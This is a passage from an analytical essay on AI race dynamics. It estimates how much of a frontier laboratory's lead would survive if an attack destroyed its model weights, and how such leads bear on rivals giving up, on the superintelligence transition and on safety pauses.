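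The evidence that Anthropic is progressing faster is much stronger than the evidence for how much of that speedup it would lose if the model were destroyed. Staff surveys suggest that AI helps a great deal, but METR has warned that such surveys are hard to calibrate. Anthropic could get better evidence by comparing teams that temporarily lost access to the best internal model with teams that kept it.

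#### Whether the pace will keep rising

METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the following 12 months, though its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner, even as ideas become harder to find.

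The recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja describe had not begun by October 2026. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. At about twice the earlier pace, a seven-month lead equals about 14 months of progress at the old rate. That is a substantial advantage, but much smaller than the gap between a superintelligence and everyone else.

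### When a small lead makes the follower give up

Economists have studied whether a small lead can settle a race even when the pace never changes. The standard source is *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983).

Suppose two companies are competing for a patent worth $100 million, and research costs each of them $10 million a month. The leader needs five more months and the follower six. Each can see how far the other has got, and neither can work faster. If both continue, each spends $50 million before the leader wins the patent, and the follower gets nothing. The follower foresees this and gives up immediately. It would do the same if it were only one day behind.

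The follower has a reason to continue if it might overtake the leader, which economists call leapfrogging. Fudenberg and colleagues discuss two ways this can happen. Discovery may depend partly on luck, so the follower sometimes finds the answer first. Or the leader may be slow to notice what the follower is doing, which lets the follower speed up and get ahead before the leader responds.

In the strict version of the race, a leader with a small advantage would lose if its weights were destroyed. An attack that delayed it by one day more than its head start would make it the follower, and it would give up. If its lead were shorter than five days, a five-month setback would therefore do no more harm than a five-day one.

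AI development in 2026 doesn't look much like that race. The second-best model still earns money. Developers hide their best models from one another, and new methods such as reasoning models can change the ranking. First place passed between laboratories nine times from February 2024 to June 2026. Chinese developers have trailed by about seven months for years without giving up.

Investors could still produce a similar result. A developer that mostly rents its chips needs money to continue, and investors might refuse to pay for a rebuild if they thought only the first laboratory to automate research would earn a return. The developer could then have to stop competing before anyone knew whether being first was decisive.

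Giving up would be much less attractive to a government than to a company. A company that leaves a patent race loses only the patent, but a state that expects to be dominated has strong reasons to keep going. It can also steal from the leader or sabotage it, which the economists' model doesn't allow. A government might therefore attack when faced with a lead that would make a company quit. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might even prefer war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing rivals' AI models.

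### The lag between the first project and the second

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the lag between the first project and the second with the length of the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another one starts. If it takes many years, several projects will go through it together and none may ever be far ahead. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

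Lags in past technology races have varied widely. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but the first American satellite reached orbit only four months after Sputnik. The lags in AI are towards the short end of this range, from under two months for the closest laboratories to about seven months for China.

The table applies Bostrom's comparison to erased weights. The leader is seven months ahead of a follower and about to start the transition when an attack destroys its model. The leader spends six months rebuilding the model and makes no other progress in that time. The transition takes both sides equally long. The last two columns show how much of the transition the follower has completed when the leader finishes.

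| Length of transition | Without an attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 0% | 67% |
| 7 months | 0% | 86% |
| 12 months | 42% | 92% |
| 3 years | 81% | 97% |

The attack makes the most difference when the transition lasts seven months, the same length as the original lead. The leader would have finished just as the follower started, but with its lead cut to one month, it finishes when the follower is 86% of the way through. In a three-year transition, the two would have been close even without the attack. In a one-week transition, the leader still finishes before the follower starts, because its remaining one-month lead is longer than the transition. But if the rebuild had taken eight months, the follower would have finished the one-week transition before the leader got its model back.

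David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, argued that the transition could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which they think would give rivals time to intervene. On the longer estimates, the two sides' transitions would usually overlap even if one side needed six months to rebuild, and the outcome would depend on how much damage a partly developed system could do or prevent.

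The assumption that both sides' transitions take equally long is doubtful. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would run far fewer AI researchers, so its transition would probably last longer. That makes a lead over China safer than the table suggests, but not a lead over another American laboratory with as many chips.

### A lead as time for caution

A developer can also use its lead to slow down, test its models more thoroughly, and fix the problems it finds. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so he wants that lead to be as large as possible. Qian couldn't get a clear answer in Washington about how large a lead would be enough, and worries that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down, because no lead would ever feel safe.

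The conversion formula gives Qian's question a conditional answer. Suppose a developer wants to be able to stop for P months and still keep its place after an attack. Its lead has to be longer than

P + (q − k)R.

A six-month stop followed by a six-month rebuild at half the normal progress would use up nine months of lead. A seven-month lead over China would cover either the stop or the rebuild but not both. P is hard to choose because nobody knows how long it would take to make a much more capable system safe. If it would take several years, none of the leads measured so far would be enough, and the developer would need an agreement with its rivals.

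A rebuild is a poor substitute for a planned pause because the developer no longer has its best model to study. If AI helps with safety research, that work also slows down. By the time the developer has rebuilt the model, its lead is smaller and its investors and customers have probably waited for months, so it may be tempted to shorten its tests.

At a faster pace of AI progress, a three-month lead still allows a three-month pause. The pause would be more useful if AI sped up safety research as much as everything else. If safety work depends on slow human judgement, the developer would have to do the safety work for four times as much new capability in the same three months.

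#### How laboratories have used their leads

Events in 2026 only partly fit Amodei's limit. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer when it was slightly behind Anthropic, so it didn't wait for a comfortable lead. But it was responding to a serious incident, and several rivals slowed down too.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Amodei published his call for a slower pace while METR was at Anthropic, where it found that progress had roughly doubled. He was asking for coordinated action, so Anthropic's speed doesn't contradict him. But it does suggest that the company was still adding to its lead and hadn't started giving any of it up to slow down.

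Qian thinks Americans overestimate how quickly China would take advantage of a slowdown. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin working at American institutions in 2019, for example, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If she's right, q would stay near 1 while the Americans paused, and the lead would shrink at the expected rate without suddenly collapsing.

Competition between American laboratories is a bigger obstacle to a pause than competition with China. A laboratory two months ahead of its closest competitor can't pause for three without losing first place, even if China is seven months behind. If the American laboratories agreed to pause together, they could use the whole national lead. An attack on one of them would shorten that lead much less than an attack on all of them, so the others would still have time to pause, provided they didn't use the attack as a chance to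 race ahead.

### Ordinary competition

If AI remains a normal business, a developer that loses its lead can recover it, though doing so is expensive. Customers who leave during the rebuild can return for a better model, and no single release ends the competition. Google came back from almost a year behind, though others have since overtaken it. In that case, the months without a competitive product may matter more than the developer's exact position when it returns.

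A few months can still be decisive for one company. In early November 2026, Anthropic was preparing for a public share offering later that month, which KSL said could be the largest ever. A laboratory that lost its best model just before an offering might have to postpone it or accept much less money, while its competitors went on raising capital and reserving chips. It could rebuild the model within six months and still spend years with less compute than planned.
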